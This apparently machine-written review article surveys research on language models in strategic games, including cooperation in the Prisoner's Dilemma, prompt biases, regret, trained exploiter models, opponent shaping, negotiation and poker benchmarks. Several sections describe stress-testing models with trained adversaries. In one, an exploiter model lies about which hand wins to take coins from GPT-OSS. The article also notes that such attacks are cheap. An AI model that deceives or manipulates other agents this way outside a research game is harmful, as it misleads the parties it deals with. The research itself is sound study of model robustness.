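Llama 3.3 70B is the easiest to exploit because it cooperated more often after its opponent defected than after its opponent cooperated. Affonso's standard Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 3 points for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the models' cooperation rates held in that game, an opponent who always defected against Llama would average about 1.9 points a round, compared with 0.4 for one who always cooperated. Against Claude Opus 4.6, always defecting would average about 1.2 and always cooperating about 2.8.

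Affonso describes the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders that play something like grim trigger, and Opus 4.6 as closer to tit-for-tat. These figures don't establish that difference, because both strategies defect right after the opponent defects, so a cooperation rate near zero fits either one. Telling them apart requires checking whether the model resumes cooperating once the opponent does, as Akata and colleagues did with the script that defected once.

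The models differ more clearly in the last round, where defecting earns more whatever the opponent does and the opponent cannot retaliate later. In experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of games up to round 9 and in none at round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, so an opponent who defected at the end would often have collected the largest payoff. If only points matter, this cooperation is a mistake, although Affonso notes that Opus may value cooperation itself.

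Cooperation rates can change sharply between versions of a company's models. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso ran only one trial of each match-up for the nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, so small differences among them mean little.

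An earlier study, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), gave almost the opposite picture of the two companies. It reports that Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even in hostile surroundings, with disastrous results. According to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, the study consisted of seven tournaments in which the models knew the probability that the game would end after each round. Older models could also be too cooperative. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against opponents that chose at random, and found that the models cooperated more than people typically do. The best response to a random opponent is to defect every time, because cooperating doesn't affect its later moves.

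### Position, stakes and language

Some of a model's choices depend on prompt details that should not matter. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B for three such biases. The models made single decisions in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but one who hunts it alone gets nothing.

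- *Position bias.* When GPT-4o answered the Stag Hunt question without reasoning first, it chose action A 25% of the time if A came first in the prompt and 74% of the time if A came second.
- *Payoff bias.* GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tended to choose the action that could lead to the largest joint payoff, even when it was not the best choice. Herr and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have mistaken this for a cooperative disposition.
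- *Behavioural bias.* GPT-3.5 tended to choose A when the researchers told it to value the common gain, and B when they told it to value its own, regardless of what they said about the other player's preferences.

The researchers then compared prompts in which a model's bias favoured the correct answer with prompts in which it favoured the wrong one. In both games, GPT-4o's accuracy was 34 percentage points lower on the second group. Asking the models to reason first weakened the biases in three models but strengthened them in GPT-4 Turbo. These were one-off decisions, but a repeated game often uses the same wording every round, so a position bias could recur each time. Affonso guarded against this by shuffling the order of the options within each round.

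#### Have the models memorised the answers?

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model might recall a familiar answer instead of working one out. To reduce this risk, Herr and colleagues left out the games' names, and Akata and colleagues replaced the names of the actions with letters. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 matched the alternating script exactly half the time under every combination of letters and units that Akata and colleagues tried. When they gradually shifted the payoffs from favouring one option to favouring the other, GPT-4 still never alternated, but it switched to whichever option it now preferred. Its choice therefore depended on the payoffs and was not a fixed answer recalled from training.

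Neutral labels can't rule out memorisation completely, because a model may recognise a game from its payoffs. A stricter test changes the payoffs so that the right answer changes too. Mistral v0.3 failed such a test when Silva raised one of the payoffs in matching pennies.

#### Multiplying every payoff

Another test multiplies every penalty by the same factor. If defecting saves a player 4 penalty points, it saves 40 when every penalty is ten times larger. The best action stays the same, so an agent that cares only about its score should not change its play.

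*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy et al., 2025) multiplied the penalties in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. In Vietnamese and at the smallest scale, Claude appeared to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them.

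The same study included a three-player game in which each player could keep 10 points or put them in a common pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and shared it equally. Even at 2.9, a player got back only 9.67 of the 10 points they contributed, so a player always scored higher by keeping the points. The models contributed more when the multiplier was higher and less as the rounds went on. Contributions often fell faster in Vietnamese than in English, but each average comes from only six to ten runs.

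*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found the same sensitivity to scale. It tested ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000 in five languages, covering 200,000 decisions. Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano each played ten-round games against itself. Scale changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions, so the average across all five doesn't describe any one model well.

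Each player also received a line describing it as cooperative or selfish. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish instruction. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini instead cooperated more under the cooperative instruction. The strange result at small scales suggests that the models may not have understood the penalties, and Han and colleagues say that their checks on the data do not settle whether they did. The comparison between languages is weaker still, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties and then asked the model to maximise its reward.

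Han and colleagues also found that a model's own previous action generally predicted its next move better than its partner's previous action did, which suggests that these models adapted only weakly to the other player. When Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) had models write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in advance, the format of the prompt also affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better.

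### When low regret breaks down

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* reported that GPT-4 had low regret in most games, but that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed at two tasks. In each round, the model received the losses that each of two actions would have produced in every earlier round. It then gave a probability for each action, so it did not have to make the random draw itself.

In an easier version, one action lost 10 points and the other lost nothing in each round after the first, and the two swapped places every round. GPT-4 detected the alternation and kept its regret low. The researchers then made the pattern harder to see. The actions still swapped places every round, but the worse one now lost a random amount between 9 and 10, while the better one's loss started at 10 and shrank over time. A player who simply chose the action with the better record so far would therefore usually pick the one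 about to lose heavily.

In the other task, the model stated its probabilities, and the program then assigned a loss of 10 to the action the model favoured and 0 to the other. A player that always puts 90% on one action loses an average of 9 points a round. The two actions together lose 10 points a round, so whichever did better over the whole game lost an average of at most 5. The player's regret therefore grows by at least 4 points a round. To avoid this, a player has to keep its probabilities close to 50–50.

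In both tasks, statistical tests could not reject the possibility that GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. In a 500-round task in which the losses alternated and then settled on one pattern, GPT-4 did better than standard learning algorithms when it saw every past loss, but much worse when it saw only the totals. A small neural network trained specifically to reduce regret did well on both tasks that GPT-4 failed. The researchers did not test any models released after 2024.

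### Models that beat people and classical strategies

Later models can be very good at finding patterns. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, people and models played rock-paper-scissors against bots from a set of 15, with 300 rounds against each bot they faced. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, which leaves the usual equilibrium unchanged. Some bots followed a simple rule 90% of the time, choosing a move based on recent ones, such as whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's moves and always countered the move they predicted.

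The human data came from 411 people in an earlier experiment. Each model played 20 games against every bot, or 90,000 rounds in all. Against the bots with simple rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. These models also reached a nearly optimal win rate sooner, although people eventually reached a similar level. The models' advantage was largest against two of the more complex bots, where people did little better than chance. No person or model learned to beat the most complex of these bots.

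OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on. The researchers suspect that it could not make good use of a long history. They contrast their results with a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues of ten-round games, in which GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people. Language models have therefore become considerably better at detecting an opponent's patterns since then.

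To find out how the players might have done it, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score well. Programs scored well here if they were simple and predicted a player's next throw. The programs selected for people and gpt-oss-120b tracked only how often the bot had made each throw, using a table with three entries. The programs for the two Gemini models also took account of the bot's previous throw, which required nine entries, and the program for GPT-5.1 used 27. These programs predicted behaviour far better than the equilibrium did, but they are hypotheses about how the players chose. The researchers do not claim that the models run anything like them internally.

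Language models also matched or beat the best of the 240 classical programs they faced in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*). Some games lasted 50 rounds, and others had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Like tit-for-tat, the models tended to start by cooperating and to retaliate when the opponent defected.

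This evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. Singh and colleagues don't name the models they tested, and they compared them with only ten people. They also emphasize the number of wins, which is a poor measure of performance in this game. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, yet it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments on total points. The paper is also inconsistent about how quickly the models adapted when an opponent changed strategy. A table shows them recovering in 3.7 rounds on average, compared with 5.4 for people, but the introduction describes the models as slower.

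*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models differed markedly in how they forgave and exploited opponents, and the same instruction to be rational moved some of them in opposite directions. Any extra cooperation a model showed towards a copy of itself came from expecting the copy to make the same choice, since models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own.

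Za and colleagues also predicted a model's choices in new scenarios from its choices in only five to ten others. Their method explained about half of the variation on average, and 70% in the best case. The models' choices therefore followed patterns that an observer could learn from few examples, though this doesn't show that an opponent could exploit them.

### Why good pattern detection does not prevent exploitation

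The best way to beat a predictable bot can itself be predictable. Against the bot that usually throws whatever would have beaten its opponent's last throw, the best response is to repeat rock, scissors, paper for the whole game. After the model throws rock, the bot will probably throw paper, so the model should throw scissors. The bot will then probably throw rock, so the model should throw paper, and then rock again. This wins about nine rounds in ten, but an opponent who noticed the cycle could win every round.

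A high score against such a bot shows that a model can detect patterns. To resist an adaptive opponent, a model must hide patterns in its own play, and models often fail to randomise without an outside source of random numbers. The rock-paper-scissors results are therefore compatible with Foster's finding that an opponent could exploit much newer models in a one-shot game.

The models did worse against scripts that adapted to them. In the rock-paper-scissors study, win rates were generally lower against bots that looked for patterns in their opponents' play. The selected programs for all players, human and model, treated the opponent as not trying to predict them in return. This was partly reasonable, since the human participants knew that each bot's strategy was fixed and the models' prompts followed the same instructions. In Singh and colleagues' tournament, the models also accumulated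 wins more slowly against adaptive strategies.

The average score can also hide predictable play. Vidler and Walsh found that repeated rock-paper-scissors between copies of GPT-4o mini drifted towards stalemate. A long run of ties gives each player the same average score as equilibrium play, even if an outsider could predict both players' throws. Affonso reports that models came close to the equilibrium in 20-round matching pennies, but their choices could still have followed a predictable order.

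Even an adaptive script follows a rule that a researcher wrote in advance. Unlike an opponent that learns, it doesn't try different strategies to find the one that lowers the model's score the most.

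## Opponents trained to exploit a model

Training an opponent against a model is the most direct way to find out how exploitable it is. Researchers keep the model fixed while another program learns by trial and error how to earn the most from it, then measure the program's gain. Foster's one-shot game didn't need this training, but a ten-round game with conversation has too many strategies to check one by one.

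Playing the model against a near-equilibrium program is a poor substitute for training an opponent to exploit the model. In *Approximate exploitability*, such a program played a weak learned agent in Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game, and won only about 30% of what a best response could have won.

### How to train an exploiter

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. The procedure has five steps:

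1. Fix the target model's weights, prompt and settings, so that its strategy stays the same throughout.
2. Have the exploiter, often a smaller language model, play a batch of games against the target.
3. Compare the exploiter's payoff in each game with its average in similar games. The difference is called the advantage.
4. Adjust the exploiter's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.
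5. Repeat until the payoff stops rising, then measure it in new games.

An exploiter's gain is only a lower bound on exploitability, because training may miss the best response. *Approximate exploitability* measured the shortfall in games where the exact value was available. Neural-network exploiters found 86% to 97% of the true value in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, but only 69% in two-player Texas hold'em against a player who always calls.

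A failed search for exploits can also make a weak player look robust. The researchers trained opponents to exploit successive versions of a chess program. They found a way to beat the version from 50,000 training steps, but not the versions from 100,000 steps or later, even though the program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. The researchers think the later searches failed because the opponent never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

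They therefore suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs. A chess player who loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one who always resigns, since a best response beats both every time, but the clever line is much harder to find. The exploiter's payoff can also show whether a target is improving. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tested a Liar's Poker program that was not a language model, exploiters earned about 1 unit a round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones.

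### Trust-and-Split

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained opponents to exploit two OpenAI models in a game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player privately receives a different hand (rock, paper or scissors). The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both propose how many coins to take.

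If the proposals add up to ten or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the game divides the coins in proportion to the proposals:

coins for player A = 10 × A's proposal / (A's proposal + B's proposal)

The game then reveals both hands and both proposals, so a player can find out about a lie and respond in later rounds.

The players earn the most combined points when they tell the truth and leave all the coins to whoever values them more. Each then averages 50 points a round, since each has the winning hand half the time. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5 points. A player who took all ten coins in every round would average 55 and leave the other with nothing.

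The exploiter was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024. Its target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, at low reasoning effort. The exploiter did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps (about 3,200 games, at 64 per batch) it started to gain at the target's expense, and the gap between their rewards kept widening. The result is an average of three training runs.

One of the exploiter's tricks was to misstate which hand wins. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS accepted this. In the example Piche and colleagues examined, the model's reasoning covered arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player was deceiving it.

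If GPT-OSS gives up all its coins in such a round, the exploiter gets 10 points instead of the 5 it would get if both asked for everything, and GPT-OSS loses 50. This is a planning failure rather than a predictable habit, because the model had the information it needed to reject the claim. The game is not zero-sum, so the gap between the players' rewards does not measure exploitability in the strict sense.

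The same thing happened with GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, also at low reasoning effort. The opponent began exploiting it after about 150 training steps, and GPT-5 nano accepted the same kind of false claim. Piche and colleagues ran this experiment only once because their access to the model was limited, so the threefold difference in training time is weak evidence that GPT-5 nano is harder to exploit.

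### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues also tried to train agents that resist exploitation. They had copies of a model play each other and rewarded each copy only for its own payoff. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy under this training. In Trust-and-Split, these agents reported their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins.

Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small neural networks, changes how much credit an action gets during training. Ordinary training uses only the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses

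Cₜ = Aₜ + βγ Bₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ

where Aₜ is the agent's advantage in round t, Bₜ is the opponent's, and the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. The number β sets the weight of the added term, and γ, which is slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more influence.

The sum measures how well the agent has been doing against this opponent. When it is positive, training favours actions that help the opponent, and when it is negative, training favours actions that hurt the opponent. For example, a generous action might have an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the opponent, with β and γ equal to 1 for simplicity. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, the credit is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so the action becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, the credit is −1 + 3 × (−2) = −7, so the action becomes less likely. The agent needs to know the opponent's advantage only during training.

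The table shows the average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents were trained on their own payoff, and the cooperative agents on the sum of both players' payoffs.

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
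| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gains from cooperation, but greedy opponents could take little from them. Piche and colleagues then froze these agents and trained new exploiters against them. On average over eight runs, the exploiters learned to cooperate.

Cooperation earned more points because the agents responded greedily to greedy opponents and cooperated again when the opponent did. Against a partner who does this reliably, asking for all the coins in every round of a ten-round game earns about 52.5 points in the first round and 27.5 in each of the other nine, a total of 300. Cooperating in every round earns 500. Switching to asking for all the coins in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate, would add only 2.5 points on average.

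Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced the right behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in Trust-and-Split. Advantage Alignment training is also unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

### Shaping an opponent that is still learning

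A player facing a frozen model can only exploit weaknesses the model already has. If the model is still learning, the player can also try to influence what it learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024.

One copy, the naive learner, received only the previous round's moves and updated its weights after every 20-round game to increase its own payoff. The other copy, the shaper, updated only after five such games and also received a running count of how often each outcome had occurred across them. The shaper could therefore learn how its moves in one game affected the naive learner's behaviour in the next, although it had no access to the naive learner's weights.

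They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each prefers to go straight while the other swerves, but both lose heavily if neither swerves. The table compares the average points per round, after training, of the shaper and its opponent with those of two naive learners.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
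|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 points and the cooperator gets nothing. If both defect, each gets 1. The opponent could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, but the shaper taught it to cooperate almost all the time while the shaper defected. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. Shapers earned nearly the same number of points against opponents that began with different tendencies to cooperate.

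In Chicken, the shaper drove straight from early in training, and the opponent learned to swerve. The result in matching pennies is harder to interpret because the opponent learned more slowly than the shaper. Naive learners had settled on fixed choices at the usual learning rate, so Garcia Segura and colleagues reduced it to a tenth for this game. Part of the shaper's gain may therefore come from ordinary exploitation of an opponent that was slow to change.

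The researchers also checked whether the shaper's extra information explained its success. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current game. This made no real difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed player seemed to benefit, averaging 2.60 points to the other's 1.38. But when new action labels changed the opponent's initial tendencies, the better-informed player averaged 1.00 and the other 3.00. Shapers still did well against an opponent with those labels.

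Shaping can also help both players. In the Stag Hunt, two naive learners averaged 1.30 points because most pairs settled for the safe but less rewarding hunt. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96 out of 4. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the shaper received a bonus for joint cooperation, it led an opponent with ordinary payoffs to cooperate and raised the opponent's average from 1.00 to 2.86.

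An opponent cannot shape a model in this way if the model's weights stay fixed between games, but it could if the developer keeps training the model on its interactions. Fixed weights may not fully protect a model, because it can also adapt to an opponent during a game. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that opponents could extort trained agents that adapted during a game, once the opponents had learned how those agents respond. When two extorting agents trained against each other, they pushed each other towards cooperation.

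### Can training reduce exploitability?

In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) tested two ways of training small models for strategic games. They first fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5 4B on examples of play by scripted strategies, many of them cooperative or fair-minded. They then applied their own method, Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization (SEPO), which rewards a model for its payoff and subtracts penalties for being exploitable, colluding and harming others.

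The table shows how much more a few scripted adversaries earned than the model, so lower numbers are better for the model. The games use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a row. In the simple negotiation, two players divide a pie of ten, while in the complex one they divide several kinds of item whose values are private. Kuhn poker is a form of poker played with a three-card deck.

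| Game | Model | Original | After examples | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Gemma | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Qwen | 5.000 | 3.125 | 1.250 |
| Auction | Gemma | 0.146 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Auction | Qwen | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Simple negotiation | Gemma | 0.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 |
| Simple negotiation | Qwen | 1.500 | 2.000 | 0.000 |
| Complex negotiation | Gemma | 0.063 | 6.031 | 0.141 |
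| Complex negotiation | Qwen | 0.781 | 1.719 | 2.031 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Kuhn poker | Qwen | 0.705 | 0.347 | 0.000 |

Arumugam and colleagues write that fine-tuning on examples made the models more exploitable in most cases. In these figures, it made them more exploitable in five of the ten cases and less exploitable in four. (Elsewhere they give different figures for Gemma in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which would make the first number six.) The harm was greatest in negotiation, where all four scores got worse. In the complex negotiation, Gemma's average payoff against ordinary opponents rose from 6.04 to 7.05, which on its own would suggest that the training had worked, but the adversaries' advantage rose from 0.063 to 6.031.

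SEPO's final scores were better than the original model's in five cases and worse in four. One of the five, Qwen's score of zero in Kuhn poker, comes from a version saved partway through training. By the end of training, the score had risen to 0.847, worse than the original model's. The scores also cover only a few scripted opponents. A zero in Kuhn poker means that two such opponents could not profit against the model, although the game is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

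It is also unclear whether the penalty for exploitability had any effect. Training compares each game with the average of its group, so a penalty that is the same for every game in the group cancels out. Arumugam and colleagues point this out and write that SEPO calculates the penalty separately for each game. But their printed algorithm calculates one penalty for each training opponent and subtracts it from every game in the group, so it would cancel out. They did not train a comparison model on payoff alone, so the improvements may have come from ordinary training.

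### Stronger targets and realistic attackers

The targets in these experiments were small models or ran at low reasoning effort. Piche and colleagues did not test whether GPT-OSS would catch the false claim about rock and scissors if it reasoned for longer. The games were also simple, with two players and few choices. Negotiation experiments have used stronger opponents, but they measure how good a deal an agent gets rather than how exploitable its opponent is.

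Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer based on Qwen3 30B against a seller based on the same model. They then tested it against a seller it had not faced in training, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. The buyer scored 0.408 on average, where 1 means capturing all possible savings. GPT-5.4 scored 0.182 as a buyer against the same seller. An attacker may therefore be able to practise on a cheap model and use what it learns against a better one.

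Gains from training against some opponents can also transfer weakly to others. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained Gemma 4 sellers of four sizes against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini buyers, then tested them on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. With the same learning rate for every size, the gain from training ranged from 0.001 for the smallest seller to 0.078 for the largest, on a scale from −0.3 to 1. When they trained the smallest seller at ten times that rate, it improved mostly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers.

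Training an exploiter directly against its target takes thousands of games, and the target must not change during training. An attacker could play those games in private by buying access to the same model. Piche and colleagues trained an exploiter against GPT-5 nano in about 56 hours on one graphics processor, for about $300 in access fees.

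## Poker against near-optimal programs

Poker combines hidden cards with bluffing, or betting on a weak hand to make an opponent with a better hand fold. Unlike negotiation, poker has programs that play very close to equilibrium. Nobody can beat such a program on average in the two-player game, so researchers can judge a language model by how much it loses to one.

Much of the research uses heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear on the table in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise it. A player with no bet to match can check (pass). Before each hand, one player puts in a small forced bet, the small blind, and the other puts in twice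 as much, the big blind. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, put the game tree at more than 10^164 nodes, far too many to calculate a model's exploitability exactly.

### Bluffs and ranges

A range is the set of hands a player might hold at some point in the game, with a probability for each. Every action changes it. Suppose that in the last betting round the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets another 100. The player has either the best hand or a bluff, and the opponent's hand beats only the bluffs. Calling risks 100 chips to win 200. If a third of the bets are bluffs, a call earns on average

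1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0

and the opponent gains nothing by always calling or always folding. If half of the bets are bluffs, calling every time earns 50 chips per bet. If none are, the opponent can fold every time, and the player's best hands never win more than the pot.

A program that plays the equilibrium gains nothing from either fault. It calls this bet half the time, so a bluff earns 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0 chips on average, the same as giving up. As long as the program keeps calling at that rate, a player loses nothing on average by always bluffing or never bluffing, so the wrong bluffing rate is a frequency mistake.

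The right action for one hand depends on the other hands the player could have held. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) describes mixing as a way to control how much a bet reveals. A player may bet a weak hand and check a stronger one, because betting only strong hands would reveal their strength.

### Removing luck from the score

Poker researchers measure results in big blinds won or lost per 100 hands (bb/100). Strong professionals win about 5 bb/100. In a two-player game, a player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average loss of 75 bb/100, or somewhat less if the opponent sometimes folds first.

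Over a few thousand hands, good cards can easily hide bad play. Provost and colleagues therefore use a correction called AIVAT. It first replaces the hand the program held with all the hands it could have held, weighted by their probabilities. It then subtracts estimates of how lucky the model was with the cards and with the program's random choices. To estimate the luck in a card, it compares the value of the position after that card with the average over all the cards that could have come. These differences average to zero, so the correction favours neither player even if the estimates are rough.

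GPT-5.4 shows how much this can matter. It won 29.05 bb/100 in actual chips from a nearly unbeatable program. Averaging over the program's possible hands cut that to 5.52, and the two luck estimates were 9.59 and 13.77:

5.52 − 9.59 − 13.77 = −17.84 bb/100

AIVAT cuts the standard deviation of the results to about a third. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a test with AIVAT needs only about a tenth as many hands.

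### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

GTO Wizard, named after "game-theory optimal", the poker term for equilibrium play, sells software for studying poker. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues at the company published results for 14 language models against its program, GTO Wizard AI. Each model played 5,000 hands, without tools or a record of earlier hands. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The table gives some of the results after the correction for luck, with one standard error.

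| Player | Result (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 ± 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 7.7 |
| Always folds | −64.6 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 ± 15.3 |
| Chooses at random | −284.9 ± 15.1 |

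GPT-4 would have lost less than half as much by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost about an eighth as much as GPT-4. The order of the top three models means little, because the gaps between them are smaller than the uncertainty. GPT-5.4 lost more than three times as much without reasoning.

Later models may do better. Li and colleagues measured a loss of 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. In Shadarevian and colleagues' card-game tournament, the frontier models lost nothing to equilibrium play, although those games were small enough to solve exactly.

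GTO Wizard has a commercial interest in showing that its program beats everyone. The program is proprietary, so outsiders have to rely largely on the company's claim that the program's exploitability is close to zero. But they can play against it through a public interface, as Li and colleagues did.

### The comparison with Slumbot

In 2022, GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. Slumbot is a specialised poker program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018. GPT-5.3 lost to GTO Wizard AI by 16.0 bb/100, which suggests that a general-purpose language model now plays poker about as well as a former champion program.

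That reading needs several qualifications. The difference of 3.4 bb/100 is within the margin of error. GPT-5.3 and Slumbot did not play each other, and a player who loses less to a third party can still lose a direct match. The engine may have changed between 2022 and 2026. Slumbot's result comes from raw chip counts because AIVAT was not available for that match.

More importantly, both figures measure only what a player loses to an opponent that does not adapt. Slumbot plays a strategy computed in advance for a simplified version of the game, which Provost and colleagues say leaves it open to exploitation, and the leading competition programs of 2016 were also highly exploitable. The comparison shows that GPT-5.3 loses about as much to this engine through expected-value mistakes as a program built for poker does, but not which of the two would lose more to an opponent that had studied its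 play.

### Misread cards and revealing raises

Provost and colleagues examined the models' explanations and choices to find out why the models lost. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, typically treating two cards of different suits as if they matched, or the reverse. Matching suits make a hand more valuable because they can lead to a flush, five cards of one suit. The error usually occurred before any shared cards appeared and affected the rest of the hand. Every model tested made such mistakes.

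Some misreadings were much worse. GPT-4 described a board with three fives as having five, which is impossible with a standard deck, and concluded that the hand would probably be a draw. Li and colleagues describe a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four, with two more fours on the table, but reasoned as though it had a king and a queen and no pair. A model can lose chips to any opponent through mistakes like these. Provost and colleagues think such errors explain only part of the gap between the models and GTO Wizard AI.

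GPT-5.3 also played predictably. When the small blind raised, GPT-5.3 in the big blind re-raised only with its very best starting hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed this could fold most hands to a re-raise and bet more freely after a call, when GPT-5.3 would rarely have a very strong hand. GTO Wizard AI re-raises with a more varied range, which makes its hand harder to guess.

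Provost and colleagues infer from the models' ranges that the models are probably highly exploitable. The matches did not show this directly, because GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents and so never took advantage of the pattern.

The ranges themselves also call for caution, for two reasons. Texas hold'em has 169 types of starting hand, and each model played about 2,500 hands in each seat, so the ranges rest on at most about 15 examples per type. The models were also prompted to maximise their winnings against a program that approximates equilibrium. Mixing actions earns nothing extra against such an opponent, so always choosing the same good action was a reasonable way to follow the instruction.

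### Can models state the right probabilities?

Wang and colleagues tested mixing more directly in August 2026. They described a situation and a hand to a model, asked how often a player should take each action, and compared the answer with that of a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies. One co-author, Philippe Beardsell, works at GTO Wizard and also co-wrote its benchmark.

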